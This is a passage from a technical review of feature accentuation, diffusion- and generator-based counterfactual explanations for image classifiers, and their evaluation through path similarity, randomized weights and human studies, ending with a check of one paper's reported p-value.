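| None | 12 | 7 | Iguana |
| Accentuate "terrapin" slightly | 12 | 10 | Iguana |
| Accentuate "terrapin" strongly | 12 | 14 | Terrapin |
| Accentuate "iguana" | 16 | 7 | Iguana |
| Remove the iguana's spines | 6 | 7 | Terrapin |

Only the strong terrapin accentuation is also a counterfactual. The slight terrapin accentuation may still help explain why the terrapin logit was as high as 7, and accentuating "iguana" may help explain the answer the classifier gave. Removing the spines changes the answer without raising the terrapin logit, so it is evidence about the iguana logit instead.

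The objectives differ in a similar way. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, write the usual counterfactual objective as

minimize λ_c · loss(f(x), y) + λ_d · d(x, x₀)

where y is the target class, d is a distance from the original image x₀, and the two λs set the balance. The loss is typically −log p, where p is the probability of the target class. With only two classes in contention, the gradient of log p is

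(1 − p) × (gradient of the terrapin logit − gradient of the iguana logit)

This pushes the iguana logit down as hard as it pushes the terrapin logit up. Apart from the factor 1 − p, it is the same as accentuating the difference between the two logits. The factor is about 0.993 for the original photograph, but would fall to about 0.007 if the terrapin logit reached 17 while the iguana logit stayed at 12. The pressure to change the image therefore fades once the classifier is confident. In feature accentuation it doesn't fade this way, because it comes from the response itself.

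A counterfactual also requires a model output that can switch from one answer to another, such as the predicted class. The response of a unit in the middle of a network only rises or falls, so there is no natural point at which it has risen far enough.

The two methods can complement each other when a photograph is misclassified. Accentuating the truck logit in the barber-shop photograph should exaggerate whatever looked like a truck. A counterfactual aimed at "barbershop" should show what change would make the classifier label the photograph correctly, which could be something else, such as a clearer view of the chairs.

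### Robust classifiers

With any of these objectives, gradient ascent on an ordinary classifier tends to produce invisible changes. One remedy is to use an adversarially robust classifier. To train one, a program finds the small change to each training image that most increases the classifier's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image.

A simple calculation suggests why the gradients of such a classifier look more meaningful. Take a logit that is a weighted sum of pixel values, and a pattern that raises n of those values by a, each with weight w. The pattern adds awn to the logit. An attacker who can change every value by ε can remove εwn, which leaves

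(a − ε)wn

If the attacker can change values by 4 levels out of 255, a faint pattern 2 levels strong counts against the correct class, so training pushes its weights towards zero. A stripe 40 levels strong keeps 90% of its contribution. The gradient of a weighted sum is just its weights, so gradient ascent on the robust version mostly strengthens patterns that are strong enough to see. Real networks are not weighted sums, but training pushes them in the same direction.

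Santurkar and colleagues used a single robust classifier to synthesize images in 2019. Augustin and colleagues credit this line of work with showing that directly maximizing a robust classifier's target probability can produce meaningful counterfactuals. They also describe a method called SVCE, which Boreiko and colleagues introduced in 2022 to keep the result near the original. It solves

maximize p(y | x) subject to ‖x − x₀‖₁.₅ ≤ r

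SVCE measures distance by raising the size of each pixel change to the power 1.5, adding the results and taking the 1.5th root. This concentrates the changes more than the ordinary L2 distance does. To increase a weighted sum of pixels as much as possible within a given L2 distance, each pixel value should change in proportion to its weight, so a value with three times the weight changes three times as much. Under the 1.5 distance, it changes nine times as much. SVCE still measures distance in pixels, though, and relies on the robust classifier to make the changes visible.

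The drawback is that the picture explains the robust classifier, which is usually less accurate than the best ordinary ones and may rely on different evidence. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, illustrated this with a robust and a standard version of the same small vision transformer. They started with images that both versions mostly recognized, and optimized them so that the robust version assigned them to a class with high confidence and the standard version did not. The objects kept their shapes but became smooth and cartoon-like, and the standard version gave the correct class no confidence. So if a standard classifier recognizes an animal partly by its fur, a picture drawn using a robust one may leave the fur out.

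### Guiding a diffusion model

A second remedy is to keep the ordinary classifier and restrict the changes with a generative prior, a separate image generator that keeps the results realistic. Some researchers used GANs, generators trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Augustin and colleagues mention one such system that worked well on datasets with a few similar classes, such as bird species, but required training a new GAN for every classifier.

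Their own method, DVCE, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at a time. DVCE adds noise to the photograph up to step 100 of a 200-step process and then removes it again. At each step, it estimates what the clean image will look like, shows this estimate to the classifier, and shifts the next image in the direction

0.1 × g_class − 0.15 × g_distance

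Here g_class is the gradient of the target class's log probability and g_distance is the gradient of the L1 pixel distance from the original, both rescaled to length 1. Rescaling lets the same two numbers work for different images and classifiers. It also removes the factor 1 − p, so the classifier's influence doesn't weaken as its confidence rises. The researchers chose a diffusion model trained without class labels so that information about the target class has to come from a classifier.

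Unfortunately, the diffusion model was not enough. With an ordinary classifier called Swin, DVCE barely changed the image. Augustin and colleagues therefore brought back a robust classifier as a guide. They take the robust classifier's gradient and, if it points more than 30° away from the ordinary classifier's gradient, they project it onto the edge of a cone with that angle. The result has the direction

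0.87 × g_ordinary + 0.5 × g_perpendicular

where g_perpendicular is the part of the robust gradient at right angles to the ordinary one, and both have length 1. A small step in this direction raises the ordinary classifier's log probability 87% as fast as a step straight along its own gradient, so the changes really do affect the classifier under study. But its own gradient produced almost nothing visible when used alone. Much of what the viewer sees may therefore come from the robust guide. Farid and colleagues likewise concluded that the guide confounds DVCE's pictures.

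Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with SVCE and with Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method that they adapted to the task. They also asked 20 people to judge the pictures:

| Measure | DVCE | SVCE | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence in the target class | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.825 |
| FID (lower is more natural) | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| L1 distance from the original | 12,799 | 5,139 | 35,678 |
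| Judged to show meaningful changes | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Judged realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Judged subtle | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

The diffusion model made the changes easier to recognize than SVCE did, though it also made them larger. Blended Diffusion scored highest for realism partly because participants could call an image realistic even if it didn't show the target class. All three methods explained a robust ResNet-50 in this comparison, so DVCE didn't need the cone. The results therefore show how much a diffusion model helps, but not how well DVCE explains an ordinary classifier.

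Farid and colleagues proposed LDCE to avoid the robust guide. Their diffusion model can remove noise with or without the target class as an input, and the difference between the two predictions gives the direction in which it would change the image to fit the class. At each location, LDCE measures the angle between this direction and the classifier's gradient. It keeps the gradient if the angle is below a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. The diffusion model's direction can therefore block changes that would raise the classifier's score for the class, but it doesn't change the image directly.

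On ImageNet photographs with an ordinary ResNet-50, LDCE without the veto changed the classifier's prediction to the target class 98.4% of the time. With a class-conditional diffusion model and the veto, this fell to 83.1%, while the FID score improved from 21.7 to 14.0. The veto made the pictures more natural but seems to have blocked some changes that affected the classifier. Blocking them is an improvement if they were only adversarial noise. But if the classifier relied on a feature that the diffusion model doesn't associate with the class, the veto could hide that feature from a researcher trying to find it.

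Farid and colleagues also checked some of their explanations on new photographs. Their counterfactuals for misclassified images suggested that ResNet-50 often failed to recognize young bald eagles because their heads were not yet white, and that it mistook painted wooden spoons for maracas and closed-toe sandals for running shoes. The researchers collected 50 photographs of each kind from the internet and found error rates of 88%, 74% and 48%. They then retrained the classifier's last layer on half the photographs, which cut the error rates on the other half by 40%, 32% and 16%.

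This is much better evidence than a convincing picture. It shows that the counterfactuals identified kinds of photograph that the classifier got wrong. It is weaker evidence for the proposed causes of those errors, because young eagles differ from adults in more than head colour.

### Searching the inputs of a generator

DiG-IN generates images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, using a sampling procedure that adds no randomness after the starting noise. The starting noise and the text signals supplied at each step therefore fully determine the image. DiG-IN runs gradient ascent on these inputs, calculating the gradient through the classifier and the entire generation process. It doesn't train the generator or need a robust classifier, so it can be used with any differentiable classifier.

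To make a counterfactual, DiG-IN proceeds roughly as follows:

1. A vision-language model writes a caption for the photograph, such as "an image of a dog at the beach".
2. DiG-IN finds inputs that make Stable Diffusion reproduce the photograph from this caption.
3. It replaces "dog" with "cat" in the caption, while preserving much of the picture's layout.
4. It adjusts the inputs to maximize log p(y | x) − d(x, x₀).

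The distance d compares the two images in pixels and in the compressed form that Stable Diffusion uses internally. It multiplies every difference by 1 − S, where S is close to 1 on the main object and close to 0 elsewhere. The object can therefore change colour and shape freely while the background stays much the same.

Augustin and colleagues asked people to compare these pictures with DVCE's. Participants considered 76.0% of the DiG-IN pictures realistic, compared with 40.4% of DVCE's. They said that 81.3% of the DiG-IN pictures showed meaningful features of the target class, compared with 63.7% of DVCE's. They preferred DiG-IN in 59.5% of comparisons and DVCE in 18.1%, and rated the rest equal.

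But two parts of the procedure weaken these pictures as explanations. Stable Diffusion has already drawn a cat before the classifier has any influence. The researchers report that replacing the word alone often leaves the classifier's confidence in the new class too low and changes more of the image than necessary, which is why they optimize the result. But the optimization still does little to remove details of the cat that the classifier ignores, because the distance penalty hardly applies to the main object. The penalty also discourages changes to the background, which can hide a classifier's reliance on the surroundings.

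Real photographs do support some of DiG-IN's findings. One version of CLIP classifies images by comparing them with class names. It labelled 14% of ImageNet's "viaduct" test images as "steel arch bridge". Counterfactuals aimed at "viaduct" mainly changed the shape of the arch, which suggests that CLIP separated the classes by shape when it should have used the material. Augustin and colleagues also retrieved real photographs of stone arch bridges, and CLIP made the same mistake on them.

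### Raising and lowering a neuron

DiG-IN can also visualize neurons in the classifier's last layer before the logits. To create a general picture of what a neuron responds to, it uses a vision-language model to list the objects in the photographs that excite the neuron most. It generates images of each object, picks the object with the highest average activation, and starts the optimization from that object. Four neurons in one network all responded to water, but the pictures showed that each responded most strongly to a different kind. Each neuron barely responded to the pictures made for the other three.

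Its *neuron counterfactuals* are closer to feature accentuation. They start from a real photograph and raise or lower the neuron's activation. The distance penalty now limits changes to the main object instead of the background, because the aim is to find cases where a classifier relies on the surroundings. For a neuron linked to the class "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. For a neuron linked to "prairie chicken", the same changes in activation added and removed dry grass. The classifier's confidence changed greatly in both cases, although the animals hardly changed.

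In another test, the researchers started from a photograph of a fireboat and changed it to increase activation along a direction that combined several neurons. This altered the surface of the water until the classifier labeled the image "great white shark", although the boat was still there and no shark had appeared.

Lowering a response helps show whether the feature was present in the original photograph. Raising the school-bus logit on a photograph of an iguana draws a bus that was never there, while lowering a response more often weakens or removes something the photograph already contains, such as the sand. The test is imperfect because an optimizer can also lower a response by adding something that inhibits the feature. But a detail that grows when the response rises and disappears when it falls is a better candidate for what the model responded to than one that only appears when the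 response rises. Feature accentuation could make the same comparison without a generator by reversing the direction v.

### Crossing the boundary between two classes

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, argue that many generator-based methods neglect how the classifier separates classes. Their method, Mirror-CFE, starts from the classifier's final features z. The classifier calculates each logit as a weighted sum of these features plus a constant. Let w be the target class's weights minus the original class's weights, and let b be the target class's constant minus the original class's constant. The target logit then exceeds the original logit by w · z + b, and the boundary between the two classes is where this difference is zero.

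Mirror-CFE moves the photograph's features z₀ straight towards that boundary and out the other side:

z_k = z₀ − 2k(w · z₀ + b) w / ‖w‖²

This is the usual formula for a reflection when k = 1. The paper's version divides only once by the length of w, which gives the same result only if that length is 1. If the original class leads by 4, the lead falls to zero at k = 0.5. At k = 0.6 the target leads by 0.8 and has a probability of about 69% in a choice between the two. At k = 1 the target leads by 4. The method can therefore produce a series of pictures from before and after the answer changes.

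Moving in a straight line reaches a given lead with the smallest change in the features. Chowdhury and colleagues train a generator to turn the changed features into an image. The generator has to reproduce real photographs from their features, make images that a second network classifies as real, and make images to which the classifier assigns the intended probabilities.

They first tried another rule that kept each generated image close to the original in pixels. The generator then added invisible noise that changed the classifier's output, much as gradient ascent does under a pixel penalty. They replaced this rule with one that compares ratios of distances. For example, if z_k is twice as far from a photograph of the target class as from the original photograph in feature space, the same should be roughly true of the generated image in pixel space.

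This ties the explanation more closely to the classifier than swapping a word in a caption does. The classifier's weights determine where the features should go, and Chowdhury and colleagues never retrain the classifier. However, many different images can have nearly the same final features, and the generator determines which of them is drawn. The direction w is also the same for every photograph for a given pair of classes. Only the starting point and the distance vary, so the direction doesn't show what was special about a particular photograph.

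### Changing sparse features and reconstructing the image

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) first change a feature inside the network, then view the result as an image. They use two large vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, which divide an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and keep a separate list of activations for each patch. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as 16,384 features, about 32 of which are active at a time.

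Let h be a patch's activations, z_k the activation of sparse feature k, and w_k the direction that this feature contributes to h. The method replaces h with

h + (γ − 1) z_k w_k

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 4 makes it four times as strong. Since an inactive feature has z_k = 0, no value of γ can create it. This rules out the school-bus problem at the step where the activations are changed. A separately trained decoder then turns the altered activations back into an image. Judging by the photographs that activated it, one feature seemed related to pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's pose or a bird in flight. In the reconstructions, the tail became whiter as the feature increased.

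To test whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues showed explanations of 1,000 features to GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images. For each feature, it saw five pairs of similar photographs and had to pick the one in each pair with the higher activation. The table gives its accuracy for features from DINOv3 on two sets of bird photographs, one of cars, and ImageNet:

| Explanation | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
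|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with high activation | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| The same, with reconstructions | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Photographs with high and low activation | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, with reconstructions | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The reconstructions raised accuracy by one or two percentage points on birds and cars and reduced it on ImageNet. Ordinary photographs with low activation helped more on every dataset. So the altered images seem to be a useful supplement for fine distinctions, such as the colour of a feather, but a poor replacement for real examples. A language model's choices may also differ from a person's.

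Gu and colleagues then passed the reconstructed images back through the network to check whether the feature had changed as intended. For features of single patches, it changed in the right direction only 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The decoder therefore often produced an image without the intended change, and a viewer could not tell this from the image alone.

The results were better for features of the network's summary token, a list of activations that combines information from the whole image. The decoder can't turn this list directly into an image, so the researchers looked for patch features that were active in the photograph and influential on the summary feature, and changed those together. The summary feature then changed in the intended direction 87.0% of the time.

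They also tried following the gradient. At one setting, this raised the summary feature by 342.5 inside the network, but after reconstruction the feature was 18.5 lower than at the start. Changing 256 sparse features by the same total amount raised it by 99.8 inside the network and by 33.9 after reconstruction. When the researchers selected 128 patch features by influence alone, 96% of them were inactive in the relevant part of the photograph. A gradient can therefore rank features highly even when they are almost entirely absent from an image. The same weakness makes plain gradient maps unsuitable as masks for accentuation.

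### Whose knowledge the picture shows

*Feature Accentuation* uses neither a robust model nor a generator. The method has biases, such as one towards low frequencies, but these contain no information about turtles. If a shell appears on the iguana, the information that produced it must have come from the classifier or from something in the photograph.

By contrast, a generator trained on thousands of turtle images and used to raise the terrapin logit may draw a shell, webbed feet and a wet rock because these things usually occur together, even if the logit responds only to the pattern on the shell. To check which additions affect the logit, a researcher could restore the original content of each region in turn. If the altered image has a terrapin logit of 14, and it falls to 8 without the shell but only to 13.9 without the rock, then the rock barely affects the logit and comes from what the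 generator learned about turtle images.

However, a classifier's behaviour on unnatural images may not matter much in practice. A generator limits the search to images that the classifier could plausibly be given, and it can change shapes in ways that are hard to achieve by strengthening details already in the photograph. Its images can also be easier to recognize. For example, DVCE's images were easier to recognize than SVCE's.

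An explanation made without a generator still draws on outside knowledge, because the picture is less realistic and the viewer has to interpret more of it. For the arrows classified as a chainsaw, the viewer might imagine a handle that the classifier never used, just as a generator might draw one.

Hamblin and colleagues support their claim that feature accentuation produces good counterfactuals mostly with example pictures. Comparing it with DVCE or DiG-IN on how often the edits change the classifier's answer, and on side-by-side ratings, would show whether this simpler method can compete by the measures counterfactual researchers use. But those measures mainly assess whether the pictures are realistic and change the classifier's answer. The people who rated DVCE and DiG-IN judged how the pictures looked and did not have to predict how the classifier would respond to another photograph.

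## Tests with internal activations, randomized weights and human participants

An accentuated photograph can look natural and change the classifier's answer without explaining the original response. In *Feature Accentuation*, Hamblin and colleagues therefore ran stricter tests of whether the network processes the altered picture as it processes ordinary photographs, and whether seeing the picture helps people predict what the network will do. They also ran a simpler check of whether the pictures depend on what the network learned in training.

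### Visualizations that show the wrong thing

A synthetic picture can excite a feature strongly and still misrepresent how the feature responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this by building networks in which the two had nothing to do with each other. One design has a unit that responds to feathers in photographs, although its feature visualization shows a donut. It uses six units:

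- One unit already in the network responds to feathers and another to donuts.
- An added classifier unit outputs 1 if the network's input is a photograph and 0 if it is a picture from feature visualization.
- Two middle units carry the feather signal and the donut signal. The classifier's output shuts off the donut signal for photographs and the feather signal for synthetic pictures.
- The final unit passes on whichever signal remains.

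The classifier was right on 99.49% of new images. The researchers gave every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 a circuit like this, which let them make each unit display another unit's visualization. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Starting from a photograph doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of deception. In a second design, Geirhos and colleagues added units to a ResNet-50 that stay at zero for photographs and switch on only when a response rises far above its usual range. Gradient ascent pushes responses that high, so optimizing each of the 512 units in one layer produced nearly the same picture, even when the optimization started from a photograph.

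That experiment did not penalize distance from the photograph. A penalty might keep the response low enough that the added units never switch on. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a method that stops below some threshold could avoid this trick, but they expect that anyone who knew about such a defence could design around it.

The researchers manipulated these networks, but a maximum can be uninformative even without tampering. For example, two features could respond differently to a row of images numbered from 0 to 1. The first feature's response stays at 0 until the halfway point, then rises to 1 at the end of the row. The second feature's response rises from 0 to 1 by the halfway point and stays there. Someone who saw only the images at the two ends couldn't tell the features apart, even though the first feature's response to the middle image is 0 and the second's is 1.

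Geirhos and colleagues proved that the same ambiguity exists for neural networks in general. Knowing which images produce a feature's lowest and highest responses doesn't guarantee better predictions of its responses to other images, unless we already know a lot about the feature. This is a worst-case result, so a visualization may still be useful for many real features.

The proof doesn't rule out feature accentuation, which concerns only one photograph and pictures close to it. But two features can respond the same way to a photograph and its accentuated version, then differently to another photograph, so researchers still need to test the explanation on other images.

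### Path similarity

Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar mismatch in an unmodified network. They reasoned that if a synthetic picture of a cat explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate similar units to photographs of cats on its way through the network. They measured this path similarity by correlating the activations that two images produce in each layer.

They used Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their sizes. Suppose four units have activations (5, 0, 2, 1) for one cat photograph and (9, 1, 4, 2) for another. The units rank in the same order both times, so the correlation is 1. A synthetic cat image with activations (0, 6, 1, 3) reverses the order, so its correlation with each photograph is −1.

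Two photographs of cats won't match perfectly either, so the researchers rescaled the results. A score of 1 means a visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them only as much as photographs of other classes do. For example, if the correlation is 0.30 within a class and 0.10 between classes, a visualization with a correlation of 0.15 scores 0.25.

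An exhaustive comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers chose ten classes at random and made ten visualizations of each class logit in InceptionV1. In the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0. The activations for a synthetic cat differed from those for real cats about as much as the activations for a photograph of an airplane or a pizza would. Scores rose in the last third, which is nearest to the logit being maximized.

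Unfamiliar subject matter alone doesn't account for the low scores. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with NINCO, a collection of photographs of things that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. Two NINCO photographs of the same kind of thing had much more similar paths than a visualization and a photograph of its class did, except in the last few layers.

They recommend this check for any new visualization method, but describe passing it as necessary and not sufficient. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, because it activates the same units as real photographs of cows, but would wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows. The correlation covers every unit in a layer, including those that have no effect on the feature.

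### The result for accentuated photographs

Hamblin and colleagues followed this recommendation. They took 50 random ImageNet classes and kept the 1,751 validation photographs that InceptionV1 classified correctly, about 35 per class. They accentuated each photograph towards its own class with λ set to 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10.

They then correlated each accentuated picture's activations with those of natural photographs of the same class, using Pearson's correlation, which does take the sizes of the activations into account. They left out the photograph from which each accentuation started, since the two would match trivially well. For comparison, they also correlated the natural photographs' activations with one another.

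Ordinary feature visualizations did badly again, but the accentuated pictures resembled the natural photographs more closely, on average, than the photographs resembled one another. Hamblin and colleagues call such pictures "super-natural".

The score depended on λ. Without a penalty, the accentuated pictures behaved more like ordinary feature visualizations. A strong penalty gave excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers, so moderate values of λ gave the best overall results. Changing the regularization layer made little difference, although the earliest and latest layers tested did slightly worse than the others.

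Hamblin and colleagues conclude that accentuations activate features through the same circuits as natural images. This is evidence against a serious worry that the method might raise a logit by a route that no photograph uses. It is less clear why accentuated pictures score higher than real photographs, or whether a higher score makes them better explanations.

### Why a typical picture can outscore a photograph

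A simple model illustrates how this could happen, though real activations are more complicated. Suppose that a photograph's activations in some layer are the sum of two patterns, m and e. All photographs of the class share m, the class average, while e is particular to the photograph and unrelated to m or to any other photograph's e. Suppose also that both patterns have a variance of 1 across the units in the layer.

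Two photographs then share m but not e. Their activations have a covariance of 1 and each has a variance of 2, so their correlation is

1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

A picture whose activations were exactly m would have a variance of only 1. Its correlation with any photograph of the class would be

1 / (1 × √2) ≈ 0.71

By this measure, a picture with nothing particular about it is more natural than any real photograph. A picture can also get part of the way there:

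| Picture | Activations | Correlation with another photograph of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | m + e | 0.50 |
| Class pattern doubled | 2m + e | 0.63 |
| Particular pattern halved | m + e/2 | 0.63 |
| Class pattern only | m | 0.71 |

The two middle rows have the same score because correlation doesn't depend on overall scale, and 2m + e is twice m + e/2. The test therefore can't show whether accentuation added typical features of the class or removed what was distinctive about the photograph.

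Either change could raise the score without explaining the original response. For example, if an iguana's spines are hidden in the photograph, adding them may bring the image's activations closer to those of other iguana photographs, but the spines can't have contributed to the original classification.

Hamblin and colleagues also measured how closely the accentuated pictures followed the paths of their own seed images through the network, and found that this similarity increased with λ. They note that a picture with a high class score may follow pathways that occur in other images rather than those of its seed. This supports their claim that the network processes the picture naturally, but it is a drawback for a local explanation, which is meant to explain the response to this particular photograph rather than to others of its class.

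The test setup also accounts for part of the high score. The optimization starts from a correctly classified photograph, which would score about as well as other natural photographs if nothing changed, and the penalty limits how far the activations in mixed3a can move. A visualization that starts from noise has neither advantage. The objective therefore comes close to requiring high similarity in the early layers, so the later layers provide more independent evidence.

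This problem is greater for methods that optimize directly for natural activations. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) synthesizes an image by matching the distribution of activations in each channel to that of real reference photographs, instead of maximizing a response. We expect such images to have fairly natural activations whether or not they explain the feature.

*VITAL* suggests a way to deal with the cow on grass. When Görgün and colleagues visualize a unit inside the network, they multiply each activation by an estimate of its relevance to that unit. Grass may appear in many photographs of birds, for example, but it should get little weight if the unit detects beaks. A path similarity test could weight its correlations the same way, so that it mainly compares the activations that contributed to the feature.

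A harder test of accentuation would use photographs that don't belong to the target class. Hamblin and colleagues tested only photographs that the model classified correctly, so their result doesn't cover the barber shop that InceptionV1 misclassified as a truck. A researcher could accentuate the truck logit in that photograph and check whether its middle-layer activations moved towards those of real trucks. If the logit rose but those activations moved no closer, the accentuated image would be exciting the logit in an unusual way.

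### Randomizing the network's weights

Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps barely depend on a network's trained weights. The "cascading" version of their test randomizes more and more of the network's layers, starting from the top, and a good explanation should change as a result.

Hamblin and colleagues applied the test to the photograph of a junco, a small bird, that the original study had used. They accentuated it towards the four class logits it excited most in the trained network, all for birds, with λ fixed at 0.1. In the trained network, each accentuation made the picture look more like the chosen bird. After they randomized the first layers, the changes seemed to have arbitrary targets. As the randomization continued, accentuation eventually stopped changing the picture at all.

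The arbitrary changes are the result we would hope for because they show that the original pictures depended on trained weights. The unchanged pictures are harder to interpret. They technically pass the test because they differ from the original accentuations, but Hamblin and colleagues observe that the penalty had come to dominate the objective.

Randomization could cause this just by changing the scale of the responses. Suppose a change to the trained network's input can raise the logit by 2 for each unit of distance in the regularization layer. With λ = 0.1, the gain is 20 times the penalty. If the largest gain in a randomized network is only 0.05 per unit of distance, the penalty is twice the gain, so the optimizer would leave the image unchanged. A smaller λ might have produced a large change, perhaps one that resembled the original accentuation.

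A fairer test would find a new λ within the sensitive region after each stage of randomization. The remaining differences would then reflect the direction of the changes instead of their size.

Even passing the randomized-weights test cleanly would establish little, because an adversarial example also depends on a network's trained weights, yet explains nothing to a person. The test can catch methods that produce much the same picture for any network, but accentuation was unlikely to fail this way because each step follows the network's own gradient.

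### Predicting responses from example images

Tests on people address usefulness more directly. If someone understands what a unit responds to, they should be able to predict its response to a new image. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with channels from many layers of InceptionV1.

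In their main experiment, participants saw reference images that excited a channel very strongly and others that excited it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would also excite it strongly. Depending on the condition, the references were feature visualizations or real photographs, or there were none. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% of the time with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance. They were more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 participants, those who knew about neural networks did no better than the others. When participants saw just one strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to about 65% with a visualization and 73% with a photograph.

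Borowski and colleagues made the choice easy because they wanted to know the most that these images could convey. One of the two photographs was among those that activated the channel most, and the other was among those that activated it least, so participants could often succeed with only a rough idea of what the channel detected.

A follow-up study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), required a more precise understanding from participants. It showed them two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part. One square was placed where it reduced the channel's response most, and the other where it reduced the response least. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more.

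This is a test of causes, at least in a simple form. If a photograph shows a dog on grass and the channel responds to the dog's face, covering the face should matter more than covering the grass. The researchers recruited 50 people online for each kind of reference image and compared five conditions:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Feature visualizations | 67% |
| Photographs, photographs blurred except for the key patch, or a mixture of photographs and visualizations | 66–67% |

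Visualizations helped, but no more than the alternatives did. The 7-point improvement over no references also looks modest, given that two simple rules that ignore the channel each reached 63% accuracy. One rule was to always choose the copy in which the main object was less covered, and the other was to choose the copy whose square covered the less varied part of the picture. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores.

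Each square was 90 pixels wide and covered about 16% of a picture 224 pixels wide. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that squares of a fixed size can't precisely cover the part that matters. The task can therefore show whether people know roughly where the important content is, but not whether they know exactly what it is.

### The study of accentuated images

The human study in *Feature Accentuation* concerned a harder case, in which a unit responds strongly to an image that looks unlike the one that activates it most. For example, a single photograph of a dog may do little to explain why the same unit responds to a spoon. Hamblin and colleagues expected an accentuated version of the spoon image to help more.

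They chose 50 random units from the mixed4e layer of InceptionV1 and built one trial for each:

1. They found the image crop that excited the unit most strongly. This was the dataset example.
2. From the 1,000 strongest of about 2.45 million recorded activations, they picked the crop whose overall activations in mixed4e were least similar to those of the dataset example. This was the target, the image in need of an explanation.
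3. They accentuated the unit's response in the target.
4. As the wrong answer, they chose the crop most similar to the target in mixed4e that didn't activate the unit at all.
5. As the right answer, they chose the crop that excited the unit most strongly among those about equally similar to the target.

Participants decided which of the two answers would excite the unit more. The network measured both as about equally similar to the target, so picking the one that looked more like the target shouldn't have helped much. One group saw accentuations as explanations, another saw dataset examples and the third saw no explanation. The paper reports 298 participants, but its listed group sizes (98, 97 and 98) add up to 293.

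| Explanation | Mean accuracy | Standard error | Units for which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 5.05 | 17 |
| Dataset example | 55.9% | 5.04 | 14 |
| Accentuation | 58.4% | 4.98 | 22 |

The last column adds up to 53 for 50 units, presumably because of ties. Accentuation scored highest on both measures, but its lead over dataset examples was only 2.5 points, or one extra correct answer in every 40. No explanation was the best condition for more units than dataset examples were, even though participants without an explanation did no better than chance overall.

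These accuracies are much lower than the 82% and 92% that Borowski and colleagues found, but the tasks are too different to compare the numbers. Borowski and colleagues provided several reference images and asked about photographs at opposite extremes, whereas Hamblin and colleagues matched the two answers closely and selected targets that the dataset example was unlikely to explain.

That selection is reasonable for studying unusual responses, but it puts dataset examples at a disadvantage. The study compares accentuation with a single, deliberately dissimilar photograph. A person would normally look at several, and a larger set might include one that resembles the target.

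The comparison also depends on everyone having seen the unaltered target. The target excites the unit strongly, so it is itself a useful example, and an accentuated picture still contains most of it. If only the accentuation group had seen the target, even in altered form, the original photograph alone could have produced that group's advantage.

### A p-value that doesn't fit its table

Hamblin and colleagues report that accentuations helped people more (two-sample t-test, p = .021), meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if there were no real difference. They don't say whether the test compares accentuations with dataset examples or with no explanation, and we don't get this p-value for either comparison using the errors in the table.

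Participants scored 8.1 points higher with accentuations than with no explanation. The standard error of that difference is √(4.98² + 5.05²) ≈ 7.1, so the difference is 1.1 standard errors and p is about 0.25. Scores with accentuations and with dataset examples differed by 2.5 points, or about 0.35 standard errors, and p is about 0.7. These figures show no clear advantage for accentuations over either alternative.

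The tabulated errors may be wrong for this purpose, however. They match, to the second decimal place, the formula for a group in which each participant gives only one yes-or-no answer:

√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of participants)

For accentuation, the standard error is √(0.584 × 0.416 / 98) ≈ 0.0498, or 4.98 points. But if each participant answered all 50 trials in the study, the accentuation group gave 4,900 answers, and the same formula gives a standard error of only 0.7 points. The 2.5-point lead over dataset examples would then be about 2.5 standard errors of the difference, with p near .013. That is close to the reported value, given that real participants differ from one another somewhat more than the formula assumes.

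The reported test may therefore compare accentuations with dataset examples, using each participant's average score. This is inferred from the published numbers, and the paper doesn't confirm it.

Even if the small p-value is correct, it applies mainly to these 50 trials. Adding participants makes the accuracy on each trial more certain, but doesn't show what would happen with other units. If the advantage of accentuation over dataset examples varied from unit to unit with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the average advantage across 50 units would be 30 / √50 ≈ 4.2 points, and a 2.5-point lead could easily disappear in a new sample. The number of units for which each explanation was best is no more decisive. If accentuations and dataset examples were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 14 would occur about a quarter of the time.

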